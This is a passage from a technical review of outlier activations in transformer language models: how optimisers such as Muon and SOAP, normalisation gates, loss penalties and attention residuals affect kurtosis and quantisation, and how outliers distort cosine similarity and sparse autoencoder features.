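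The largest set of comparisons uses the 125-million-parameter OPT model, trained on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. The models in each pair below differ only in the optimiser. All six models used a higher learning rate than the original recipe and omitted dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

| Architecture | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
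|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP improved perplexity and lowered kurtosis in every architecture, including the ordinary model with softmax attention and LayerNorm. OrthoAdam failed when either component was present. The two groups measured kurtosis differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that learned rotations work better than random ones.

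He and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast. Quantising to 8 bits took the Outlier Protected model with SOAP from 14.71 to 14.87, but took an ordinary model with AdamW and the original settings from 16.00 to 63.4. The two models also differed in dropout and learning rate, so the comparison overstates what the block and SOAP achieve in full precision. The effect on quantisation is still real, since ordinary models with AdamW scored at least 59 in 8 bits under all four settings tested.

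Kurtosis only roughly predicts quantisation errors. With SOAP, the gated model had more than three times the kurtosis of the ordinary model, yet its perplexity rose less when it was quantised to 8 bits.

### How Muon works

Muon gets rid of the stored matrices A and B. It keeps one running average of the gradient, as SGD with momentum does, and then changes its shape. Any matrix G can be written as

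G = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly G acts along each pair of directions. Muon's step uses UVᵀ in place of G. As Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, put it, Muon keeps the singular directions and sets all nonzero singular values to one. If a gradient has a strong pattern of size 10 and a weak one of size 1, the step contains both at size 1.

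The step rotates with the gradient. If R is a rotation, then

RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ, so the new step is (RU)Vᵀ = R(UVᵀ)

Adam's step lacks this property, as the two-parameter example showed.

Xie, Luo and colleagues describe the difference in terms of how each optimiser measures the size of a step. SGD, Muon and a simplified Adam without running averages all take the step that should lower the loss most for a given size. SGD measures size by the root of the sum of all squared elements, Adam by the largest element, and Muon by the largest singular value. A rotation can change the largest element but not the other two measures, so only Adam depends on the axes.

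Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iterations. The simplest version scales G down to X and repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each step leaves the singular vectors unchanged and changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Over four steps, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Shampoo would produce the same UVᵀ if it used only the current gradient G, because the factors it computes from GGᵀ and GᵀG would then cancel G's singular values.

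### Why Muon alone falls short

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that Muon, used in the standard way, does little to prevent outliers, even though it is rotation-equivariant. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, and the average score on ten benchmarks. The 4-bit scores are for models with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits.

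| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Benchmarks | Benchmarks in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single-scale RMSNorm | 66.7 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, embedding projection | 703 | 12.3 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
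| Muon, Adam for embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

The embedding table holds the starting vector for every token in the vocabulary. Developers commonly train it with Adam, even when they use Muon for the rest of the model. Park and colleagues found that using Muon for the embedding table too slowed training by a further 6% and made perplexity slightly worse. But if Adam makes one coordinate of the embeddings large, that coordinate is large in the residual stream from the first layer on, and later layers can add to it.

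Switching the embeddings to Muon cut excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 361, which supports this explanation. It did not fall further, probably because the normalisation layers still had a separate scale for each coordinate.

Park and colleagues instead kept Adam for the embeddings and added one learned square matrix after the embedding table and another before the output layer. Both matrices start as rotations. Adam's preferred axes in the embedding table then no longer line up with the axes of the residual stream, much as in OrthoAdam. After training, one can multiply each matrix into its neighbouring table, so the finished model needs no extra layers.

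They also replaced the usual RMSNorm with a single-scale version, in which the model learns one number per layer. A fixed scale had either slowed early training or made later training unstable, depending on its value. Only the combination of Muon, single-scale normalisation and the projections kept kurtosis near zero throughout training. Unlike OrthoAdam, it did so with ordinary softmax.

Attention sinks remained in this model, but the magnitude of its queries and keys was spread over many coordinates, none of which had extreme values. Park and colleagues found no massive activations, but they counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean, which can miss a vector of very large magnitude if that magnitude is spread evenly across coordinates.

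### Performance after a trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, one with the full combination and one with ordinary Adam. Excess kurtosis stayed low in the first model, which shows that the outliers don't simply appear later in training. With weights and activations quantised to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on the benchmarks, while the Adam model fell to 26.5, which is close to guessing on most of them.

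Without quantisation, however, the Adam model was better. It averaged 45.9 compared with 44.4 and scored higher on nine of the ten benchmarks. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 14.5 compared with 10.5. The two kinds of model had been almost equal after 100 billion tokens, so the other kind may fall slightly behind Adam with longer training. But there was only one run of each kind, and a gap of 1.5 points could also come from chance or imperfect settings.

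Qi and colleagues point out that tests of Muon often vary more than the optimiser, for example by using separate learning rates. Park and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. These rates aren't directly comparable because the optimisers take steps of different sizes, but a high learning rate makes outliers worse with Adam, so Adam might have produced fewer of them at a lower rate.

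The practical advantage of Muon and its companion changes also shrinks when engineers rotate a finished model's activations before rounding them. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave the Adam model a perplexity of 14,476 and the Muon model 45.9. SpinQuant, which learns these rotations, reduced the figures to 14.9 and 13.7. Rotating an ordinary model therefore provides much of the same benefit for quantisation, but not all of it.

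### What the optimisers cost

Park and colleagues measured the optimisers on Google's TPU chips. Memory is in units of LD², where L is the number of layers and D is the width of the residual stream.

| Optimiser | Training speed | Memory | Time to compile the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100% | 36 | 2.5 minutes |
| Muon | 97.9% | 24 | 3.8 minutes |
| Shampoo | 75.5% | 113 | 24 minutes |
| SOAP | – | 101 | At least 3 hours |

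The memory figures follow from what each optimiser stores. A typical transformer has about 12LD² weights outside the embeddings. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, for a total of 36LD² numbers including the weights. Muon stores only one, which brings the total to 24LD². Shampoo and SOAP need extra square matrices for both sides of every weight matrix, and these are especially large in the wide feed-forward blocks. *MuonQ* (2026) describes a way to reduce Muon's memory use further by storing its running average in 4 bits while keeping training stable.

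According to He and colleagues, SOAP and Shampoo make more progress per step than AdamW, which may make up for their slower steps. Whether it does depends on the hardware and the implementation. Park and colleagues did not test how either optimiser affects outliers, because compiling the training programs took too long.

### Outliers in models trained with Muon

Muon has become a practical alternative to Adam, but it is usually applied in the way that left excess kurtosis at 1,575, with the embedding table and output layer excluded. Ma makes this exclusion in *No Muon optimizer for embeding and lm_head layer*, a change to the DeepSpeed training library, and describes it as common practice. We should expect models trained this way, with ordinary normalisation layers, to have outliers unless measurements show otherwise.

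Muon can also fail in later stages of training. Fan (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, used it for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks collapsed to zero with Muon but not with AdamW. Pion, a modified version of Muon, avoided the collapse and did better than AdamW. Someone who pretrains with Muon to avoid outliers may therefore need another optimiser afterwards, and a long period of training with AdamW might bring outliers back. The instruction-tuning test with OrthoAdam doesn't show whether this would happen, because it used a small model and a different optimiser.

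Training can also reduce outliers without changing the optimiser. *TWEO*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, adds a term to the training loss that penalises extreme activations. This reduced their size from over 10,000 to below 20 without changing the architecture, and made it possible to train in 8-bit arithmetic, which raised training speed by 36%. Because the penalty acts directly on large values, it doesn't require a theory of why they arise, and its success is little evidence of whether Adam, attention or normalisation caused them.

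## Do outlier dimensions do work that something else must take over?

Researchers disagree about whether outlier dimensions are useful to a model. Kaul and colleagues consider them by-products of the optimiser. The same coordinates are large whatever the text, so they probably don't represent anything in it, and the models that Kaul and colleagues trained without outliers predicted text as well as ordinary ones.

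Qiu and colleagues argue the opposite in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, the January 2026 paper that named residual sinks. They say outliers control the size of all the other coordinates, and that removing them makes the model worse unless something else takes over this function. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that models use large components this way, but it is less clear that those components have to lie along a coordinate axis.

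### How one large coordinate shrinks the others

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size (RMS), so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. The table below shows this effect for a vector with 2,048 coordinates, one of them an outlier and the rest of size 1.

| Outlier | RMS | Other coordinates after division | Outlier after division | Outlier after a scale of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
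| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 33.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.41 | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 44.1 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 0.05 | 45.2 | 0.18 |

Doubling the outlier from 100 to 200 nearly halves the other normalized coordinates but barely changes the normalized outlier, which can't exceed √2,048, or about 45. An outlier that large would still dominate the input to the next block, but a very small learned scale prevents this. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, where coordinate 304 is the outlier dimension, Qiu and colleagues found that the scale for that coordinate differed from 1 in every layer and was as low as 0.004. Most of the other scales were close to 1.

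They call this mechanism outlier-driven rescaling, and they prove a bound on it. Let r be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, g_max the largest learned scale, and ε the outlier's own scale as a fraction of g_max. Then

RMS of the output ≤ g_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example, an outlier of 200 gives an r² of 0.951, so the output's RMS is at most 0.22 times g_max. A model could therefore use an outlier to control the size of a block's input, but the bound does not show that trained models do so.

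Qiu and colleagues compare this to attention sinks, which also scale down everything else while adding little themselves. Another precedent they mention is StyleGAN, an image generator whose developers traced large values in its internal feature maps to normalisation.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question why a model would need this rescaling. One possible reason, inferred from the formula and not tested in the experiments, is that a constant outlier could let a block detect how large the rest of the residual stream is. RMSNorm normally discards a vector's overall size, so coordinates of size 1 and coordinates of size 2 both come out as 1. With a constant outlier of 200, they come out as 0.22 and 0.41.

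Outliers could also help during training. McClendon and colleagues point out that the size of the residual stream barely affects the forward computation but considerably affects gradients, and they say this makes large activations useful.

The tiny scale at coordinate 304 is weak evidence by itself, because the model would benefit from learning to suppress that coordinate even if Adam had made it grow for no useful reason. Choosing between the two accounts requires experiments that change what the outliers can do.

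### Removing normalisation or capping the outlier

If outliers work through normalisation, they should shrink when the normalisation layers are gone, and the model should get worse. Qiu and colleagues tested this in models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. They replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which computes

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

separately for each coordinate, with learned values of α, β and γ. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a huge coordinate gives a limited output and has no effect on the others.

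They also tried keeping RMSNorm but clipping the residual stream, reducing any value above a threshold to that threshold. In a third test, they changed the feed-forward blocks, where most outliers originate. These blocks usually multiply two projections of their input after passing one of them through the swish function, u · sigmoid(u). Swish has no upper limit, so the product can become very large. Replacing swish with a plain sigmoid, which stays below 1, limits this growth.

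The table gives the largest activation and final loss for each test, with ordinary and gated attention. Attention sinks and massive activations are far weaker in the gated models, so those models' results are more informative about outlier dimensions.

| Change | Ordinary attention: largest value | Loss | Gated attention: largest value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
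| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Clipping at 10 | – | Diverged | 10 | 1.960 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | Diverged | – | – |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Sigmoid instead of swish | 1,300 | 1.975 | 800 | 1.955 |

Dynamic Tanh nearly eliminated the outliers but made the model much worse. Qiu and colleagues report a loss increase of 0.259 over the gated model. The increase over the ordinary model in the same column of their table is 0.252, which makes perplexity about 29% higher.

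The lack of rescaling may not explain all of this increase. The ungated Dynamic Tanh model trained successfully only at a learning rate of 0.0005, just over a ninth of the baseline's, and a rate that low could raise the loss by itself. The Outlier Protected block from He and colleagues has no normalisation layers but matched ordinary models, so a model can do without both normalisation and large outliers if something else keeps training stable.

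The clipping results separate the kinds of outlier better. With ordinary attention, clipping at 100 made training diverge, and clipping at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. Most of the damage in the ordinary model therefore came from interfering with massive activations and attention sinks. Outlier dimensions seem to matter much less, since capping them at less than 1% of their usual maximum made perplexity only 0.3% worse. The table has one figure per setting and no estimate of variation between runs, so a difference this small could be noise.

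Clipping is also a crude test. A clipped value passes back no gradient, which could harm training even if the outlier had no function.

Replacing swish with sigmoid raised the loss by 0.011 in the ordinary model but lowered it by 0.002 in the gated one. Qiu and colleagues infer that swish is usually better partly because it makes large outliers easier to produce, and that this advantage disappears once the model has another way to rescale. Their explanation implies that large outliers are useful to the model and not only a by-product.

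### Giving the model another way to rescale

Qiu and colleagues then tried to provide the rescaling directly. Their first method, PreAffine, multiplies each coordinate by an additional learned scale before normalisation:

PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(p · x)

The vector p has one entry per coordinate and is the same for every token. If an entry is 7, a value of 28 in that coordinate enters the RMS calculation as 196. It therefore has the effect of a large outlier, although the residual stream contains no such value.

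In the gated 2-billion-parameter model, PreAffine cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and lowered the loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single coordinate was consistently larger than the rest. Outliers still rose sharply in the first tenth of training but then quickly shrank, perhaps because p takes time to grow.

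The learned values of p are probably the best evidence that outliers have a function. The model learned to multiply coordinate 1326 by 7.19 before normalisation and by only 0.06 afterwards. This makes sense if the model uses the coordinate to raise the RMS and so shrink the other coordinates, whereas suppressing a useless by-product would not require amplifying it first.

The second method, GatedNorm, adds a gate after each normalisation layer. With y = RMSNorm(x), it computes

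GatedNorm(x) = sigmoid(W_up · swish(W_down · y)) · y

The matrix W_down compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and W_up expands them into one gate value for each coordinate. A model can therefore shrink its coordinates by any factor, depending on the token, without a large value in the residual stream. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gates add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total. Qiu and colleagues made the feed-forward blocks slightly narrower to compensate. The gates increase computing time by about 5% in this model and by less than 3% in the larger ones.

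GatedNorm did better than PreAffine on both measures. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The 24.6-billion-parameter model had an early surge of outliers with PreAffine but not with GatedNorm. The learned scales after normalisation also stayed much closer to 1 (the most extreme was 0.73), so the model no longer had to suppress any coordinate.

Adding a similar gate to the Dynamic Tanh model lowered its loss from 2.041 to 1.969. That is still 0.018 higher than the loss of the model with GatedNorm, but the difference between the corresponding models without these gates was 0.084. The lack of a way to rescale therefore seems to explain much of Dynamic Tanh's higher loss.

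Qiu and colleagues also trained larger mixture-of-experts models, all with gated attention, and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. They trained the 7-billion-parameter models on 1.2 trillion tokens and the 24-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. The last column gives scores with weights and activations stored in 4 bits.

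| Added to the model | 7B | 24B | 24B in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.73 | 52.71 | 50.89 |
| PreAffine | 42.85 | 52.99 | 49.84 |
| GatedNorm | 43.11 | 54.79 | 53.43 |

GatedNorm raised the 24-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by about 2 points. More than a third of this gain came from one benchmark, MATH, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70. Excluding MATH, the average gain is 1.4 points.

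PreAffine degraded more than the unmodified model when stored in 4 bits, although its residual stream had smaller outliers. It moves the large values into the normalisation step without removing them, so they still cause rounding errors there.

The higher benchmark scores come mostly from GatedNorm adjusting coordinates separately, rather than from removing outliers. Qiu and colleagues also tested a gate with a single value for the whole vector. It reduced outlier dimensions about as much as the full GatedNorm, but performance stayed close to that of the model without the gate. An outlier can't adjust coordinates separately because it shrinks all other coordinates by the same factor. Gated attention also has partly separate effects on outliers and performance.

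The single-value gate also supports the rescaling account. Like an outlier, it can only scale the whole vector up or down, and adding it was enough to shrink the outliers. But a maximum of 430 is still large, and in the models that mix softmax with linear attention, GatedNorm lowered the peak only from 1,100 to 780. Either the gates take over only part of the outliers' function, or some of the outliers have another cause.

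### Penalising large values directly

*TWEO* treats extreme outliers as a mechanical artefact of training and adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.01 · average of (|A| / 3)⁴

Here A stands for the residual stream's values after each block, and the average covers all coordinates, tokens and layers. A value of 1.5 adds only 0.06 to the sum being averaged, while a value of 3 adds 1 and a value of 30 adds 10,000. If one coordinate out of 2,048 had a value of 20 on every token, it would add about 0.01 to the penalty. At 30 it would add 0.05, and at 1,000 about 60,000. A value around 20 therefore adds very little to the penalty, which fits the peaks that *TWEO* reports.

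In GPT-2-style models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty lowered peak activations from a range of 823–32,889 to a range of 17–19. Perplexity improved at every size, and in the largest model it fell from 13.84 to 12.39. Two of the four comparison models collapsed during training, and *TWEO* uses their best checkpoints from before the collapse, so those two comparisons are less reliable. In vision transformers, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

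Two observations led to the claim that outliers are mechanical. A trained Qwen2.5-0.5B model produced values above 1,000 even when its input was random noise, whereas the same architecture with random weights produced none above 10 on real text. The researchers also traced one outlier to specific weights. Ignoring the nonlinear function, a feed-forward block multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Output k is then

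yₖ = Σᵢ sᵢ (w · uᵢ)(vᵢ · x)

where w is row k of B, and sᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and directions of A. The output becomes huge when w lines up with uᵢ and x lines up with vᵢ. In the first outlier-producing layer of a vision transformer, the largest singular value alone gave 18.189 × 9.185 × 5.617, or about 938. Including the nonlinear function gave 884, and the actual value was 880.

This explains how the weights produce an outlier, but not why training led to such weights. The noise experiment doesn't settle that either, because an outlier that regulates the size of other coordinates would also appear with any input.

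The good performance of the *TWEO* models doesn't necessarily contradict Qiu and colleagues' clipping results, because the penalty depends on an outlier's absolute size, while rescaling depends on its size relative to the other coordinates. An outlier of 20 among values of 0.1 shrinks those values by the same factor as an outlier of 200 among values of 1. Because each block normalises its input, a model can make its whole residual stream smaller with little loss of performance. A *TWEO* model could therefore keep outliers that are large relative to the other coordinates, and the peak value alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. A penalty also gives the model a gradient towards smaller values from the start of training, whereas clipping only cuts off large values.

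### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

Outlier dimensions have their clearest specific function in the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and had it predict the next token. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median size across the passages was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

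Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token. In a separate test, they kept only the outlier dimensions and set the rest to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
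| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of common words. Across the passages, Pythia-12B normally predicted 7,504 different tokens, and 11,116 without its outlier dimensions. With only the outlier dimensions, it predicted 195, and "the" made up almost a third of its predictions.

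This preference is nearly constant. When Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, its outlier dimensions still favoured "the" about as strongly as when it predicted "the". The other 5,084 dimensions favoured "States" strongly enough to outweigh them.

A constant coordinate can do this through the output layer, which scores each word v as Σⱼ hⱼUᵥⱼ, where h is the final vector and U is the output matrix. If coordinate j always has a value near c, it adds about cUᵥⱼ to the score of word v in every context, which is a fixed bonus or penalty for that word. Common words are much more likely to be right, so it makes sense for a model to give them a bonus by default and override it when the context makes other words more likely.

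The bonus for common words doesn't depend on outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension in its last layer but already predicted common words too often. More appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and zeroing them began to matter only then. OPT, Gemma and StableLM don't show the same pattern. Macocco and colleagues conclude that many models learn to use outlier dimensions to favor common words, but that this isn't necessary.

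Most of these outlier dimensions also differ from the ones Qiu and colleagues studied. Most aren't outliers in earlier layers, and the last feed-forward block and the final normalisation layer produce them. A training change that removes residual sinks might therefore leave these dimensions in place, or it might remove them, in which case the model would have to learn another way to favour common words. Kaul and colleagues' models had normal perplexity without outliers, so a replacement must be easy to learn.

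### A new residual design with larger outliers

Attention residuals, a 2026 change to the residual stream, offer a different test. In an ordinary transformer, each block reads the plain sum of all earlier outputs. With attention residuals, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes them, each block reads a weighted average of those outputs:

weight on earlier output i = softmax over i of (q · RMSNorm(oᵢ))

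Each block learns its own vector q. A large value from an early block no longer has to stay in the stream, because later blocks can give the early block's output little weight. This might lead to fewer outliers.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, found the opposite. They added attention residuals to trained models, then trained both these models and copies with the ordinary residual stream for another 500 steps. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B.

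| Version | Kurtosis | Largest value | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 3.07 | 5.2 | 9.05 | 9.85 |
| Attention residuals | 91.7 | 84.4 | 8.98 | 30.19 |
| Attention residuals, softmax-1 between tokens | 3.08 | 13.8 | 9.07 | 10.42 |
| Attention residuals, softmax-1 between tokens and layers | 3.03 | 12.5 | 9.00 | 9.36 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the outliers to the second softmax, which forces the weights on earlier outputs to sum to one. A block therefore can't read almost nothing from those outputs, just as an attention head can't attend to nothing. Softmax-1 allows the weights to sum to nearly zero, and when Luo and colleagues used it, the outliers largely disappeared.

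Judging from the table, the explanation seems incomplete. Using softmax-1 only between tokens lowered kurtosis to 3.08, even though the new softmax over layers was unchanged. The new softmax therefore doesn't produce the outliers alone, but it may amplify an effect that begins in ordinary attention.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Luo and colleagues used an unofficial implementation. They also changed the architecture of models that were already trained, so the sudden change might have caused the outliers. Their kurtosis near 3 for an ordinary Llama model is surprisingly low, since other groups measure values in the hundreds for models trained with Adam. They average over many kinds of output inside the model, which may hide outliers in the residual stream.

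Other results for attention residuals are more favourable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a version that groups layers into blocks lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), output sizes varied widely between blocks in the grouped version, but much less when each layer could attend to every earlier output. Neither result shows whether models trained this way from scratch have more outlier dimensions than usual. If they do, attention residuals would be another case where a normalisation step with a fixed total leads to extreme values.

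### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts may be compatible. Rescaling could explain why a model has a very large component, while the optimiser and the learned scales could explain why that component lies along a coordinate axis. This is an inference from the published results, and no experiment described here tests it directly.

A large component can rescale the others without being concentrated in a single coordinate, because rotating a vector doesn't change its RMS. In the earlier example, an outlier of 200 made the RMS 4.53. Spreading that component evenly over all 2,048 coordinates would add only about 4.4 to each. The RMS would still be about 4.53, so dividing by it would shrink everything else just as much.

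The next step is to stop the large component from affecting the block's output, which can be easier if the component lies along one coordinate. A single learned scale of 0.004 then removes it. If the component is spread over all the coordinates, separate scales can't remove it without also removing everything else. The block's weight matrix W can still remove a component in any direction u if Wu = 0, but training has to establish this in every matrix that reads from the stream. A component along one coordinate is therefore easier to remove when normalisation has one scale per coordinate, but not when it has a single scale.

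This fits Kaul and colleagues' ablation, in which OrthoAdam and softmax-1 prevented outliers when normalisation used a single scale, but not when it used a separate scale for each coordinate. Single-scale normalisation also greatly reduced outliers in Park and colleagues' models trained with Muon.

Separate scales can't be the only reason for the alignment, though, because Adam produced outliers even with single-scale normalisation. Separate scales also may not always bring outliers back, since He et al. found low kurtosis with SOAP and ordinary LayerNorm.

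Nobody has shown that the models with low kurtosis still contain a large component in some other direction, and the vector lengths in Kaul and colleagues' models don't settle the question. If the rescaling were essential, these models would need either such a component or another way to rescale. If they have neither, the by-product account is closer to the truth.

One could test this by measuring how much of the variance lies along PC1 in a model trained with OrthoAdam, and checking whether the matrices that read from the residual stream map that direction to nearly zero. Adding GatedNorm to the same model would test it further. If the model uses a hidden direction for rescaling, activations along that direction should shrink once the gates can do the rescaling, and the token vectors should become shorter even though kurtosis is already near 3.

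## How do outliers distort sparse autoencoders and similarity measures?

Large components make a model harder to analyse. They can make unrelated words look almost identical, hide most of an SAE's reconstruction error, and prevent many of its features from activating. Analysts can correct much of this without retraining the model, so a training change is worthwhile for interpretability alone only if it works better than these corrections.

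### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two token vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split this measure by coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and each term of the sum is one coordinate's contribution. They computed the terms for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models with 768 coordinates each. In the last layer of GPT-2, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

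In XLNet's last layer, for example, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 therefore contributes about 180² = 32,400 to a typical vector's squared length, and the other 767 coordinates together contribute about 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455. Two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 32,400/32,855, or 0.986.

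These coordinates vary between tokens, so they affect the differences between cosines as well as their overall level. A perfectly constant offset would do limited harm, because it would raise all the cosines together and the other coordinates would still determine how they differ. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer, cosines based on the other 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original cosines. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the remaining ones explained 23%. The coordinates that dominated the cosine also weren't the ones that changed the models' predictions most when set to zero, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

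To correct this, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. This works because the large components lie along coordinate axes. If training had rotated them away from the axes, the raw cosines would be just as distorted, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would no longer single out the large component.

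The problem still affects current research. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when each word was represented by the average of its token vectors, almost any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 until the first token was excluded. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in different languages. For Google's Gemma models, the comparison required first setting the coordinates with massive activations to zero. The similarities across all the models tested then ranged from 0.48 to 0.82.

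### Features that can never activate

An SAE feature that never activates on any input is called dead, and it wastes space in the dictionary. With the same SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to coordinates they call outliers, which have large and nearly constant values. Before SAE training begins, these values already determine whether many features will end up dead.

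Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature starts with a random encoder vector w of length 1 and activates when w·x is positive. If w has a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes 10. The combined contribution of the others has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never outweighs the 10, and the feature activates on every input. With a weight of −0.01, the feature never activates. Such a dead feature gets no gradient, so training can't correct its encoder weights.

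The general case starts by splitting each token's vector x into the average μ over all tokens and the deviation from it:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is a fixed shift for each feature, and the second depends on the input. Because w points in a random direction, the shift varies between features roughly like a Gaussian with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The second term varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations.

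Over 100,000 inputs, the largest value of a Gaussian quantity is about C = 4.26 standard deviations above its average. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, since no input is likely to lift it above zero. Dividing that threshold by the spread of the shifts gives the expected share of dead features:

share never positive = Φ(−C/γ), where γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

Φ(z) is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The width d cancels, so the result depends only on γ, the size of the average vector relative to the variation around it.

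Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest feature values on each input. A feature that is never among the k largest is dead. When γ is large, the same features are among the k largest on every input, and the share of dead features is about Φ(t − C/γ). For an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, t is 2.42.

| γ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | – |
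| 5 | 19.7% | 94% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98% |

The second formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so the table omits its value for γ = 2. The share of features that are never positive can't exceed one half, because random weights are as likely to give a positive shift as a negative one. The share that TopK never selects can approach 99.2% when it selects the same 64 features every time.

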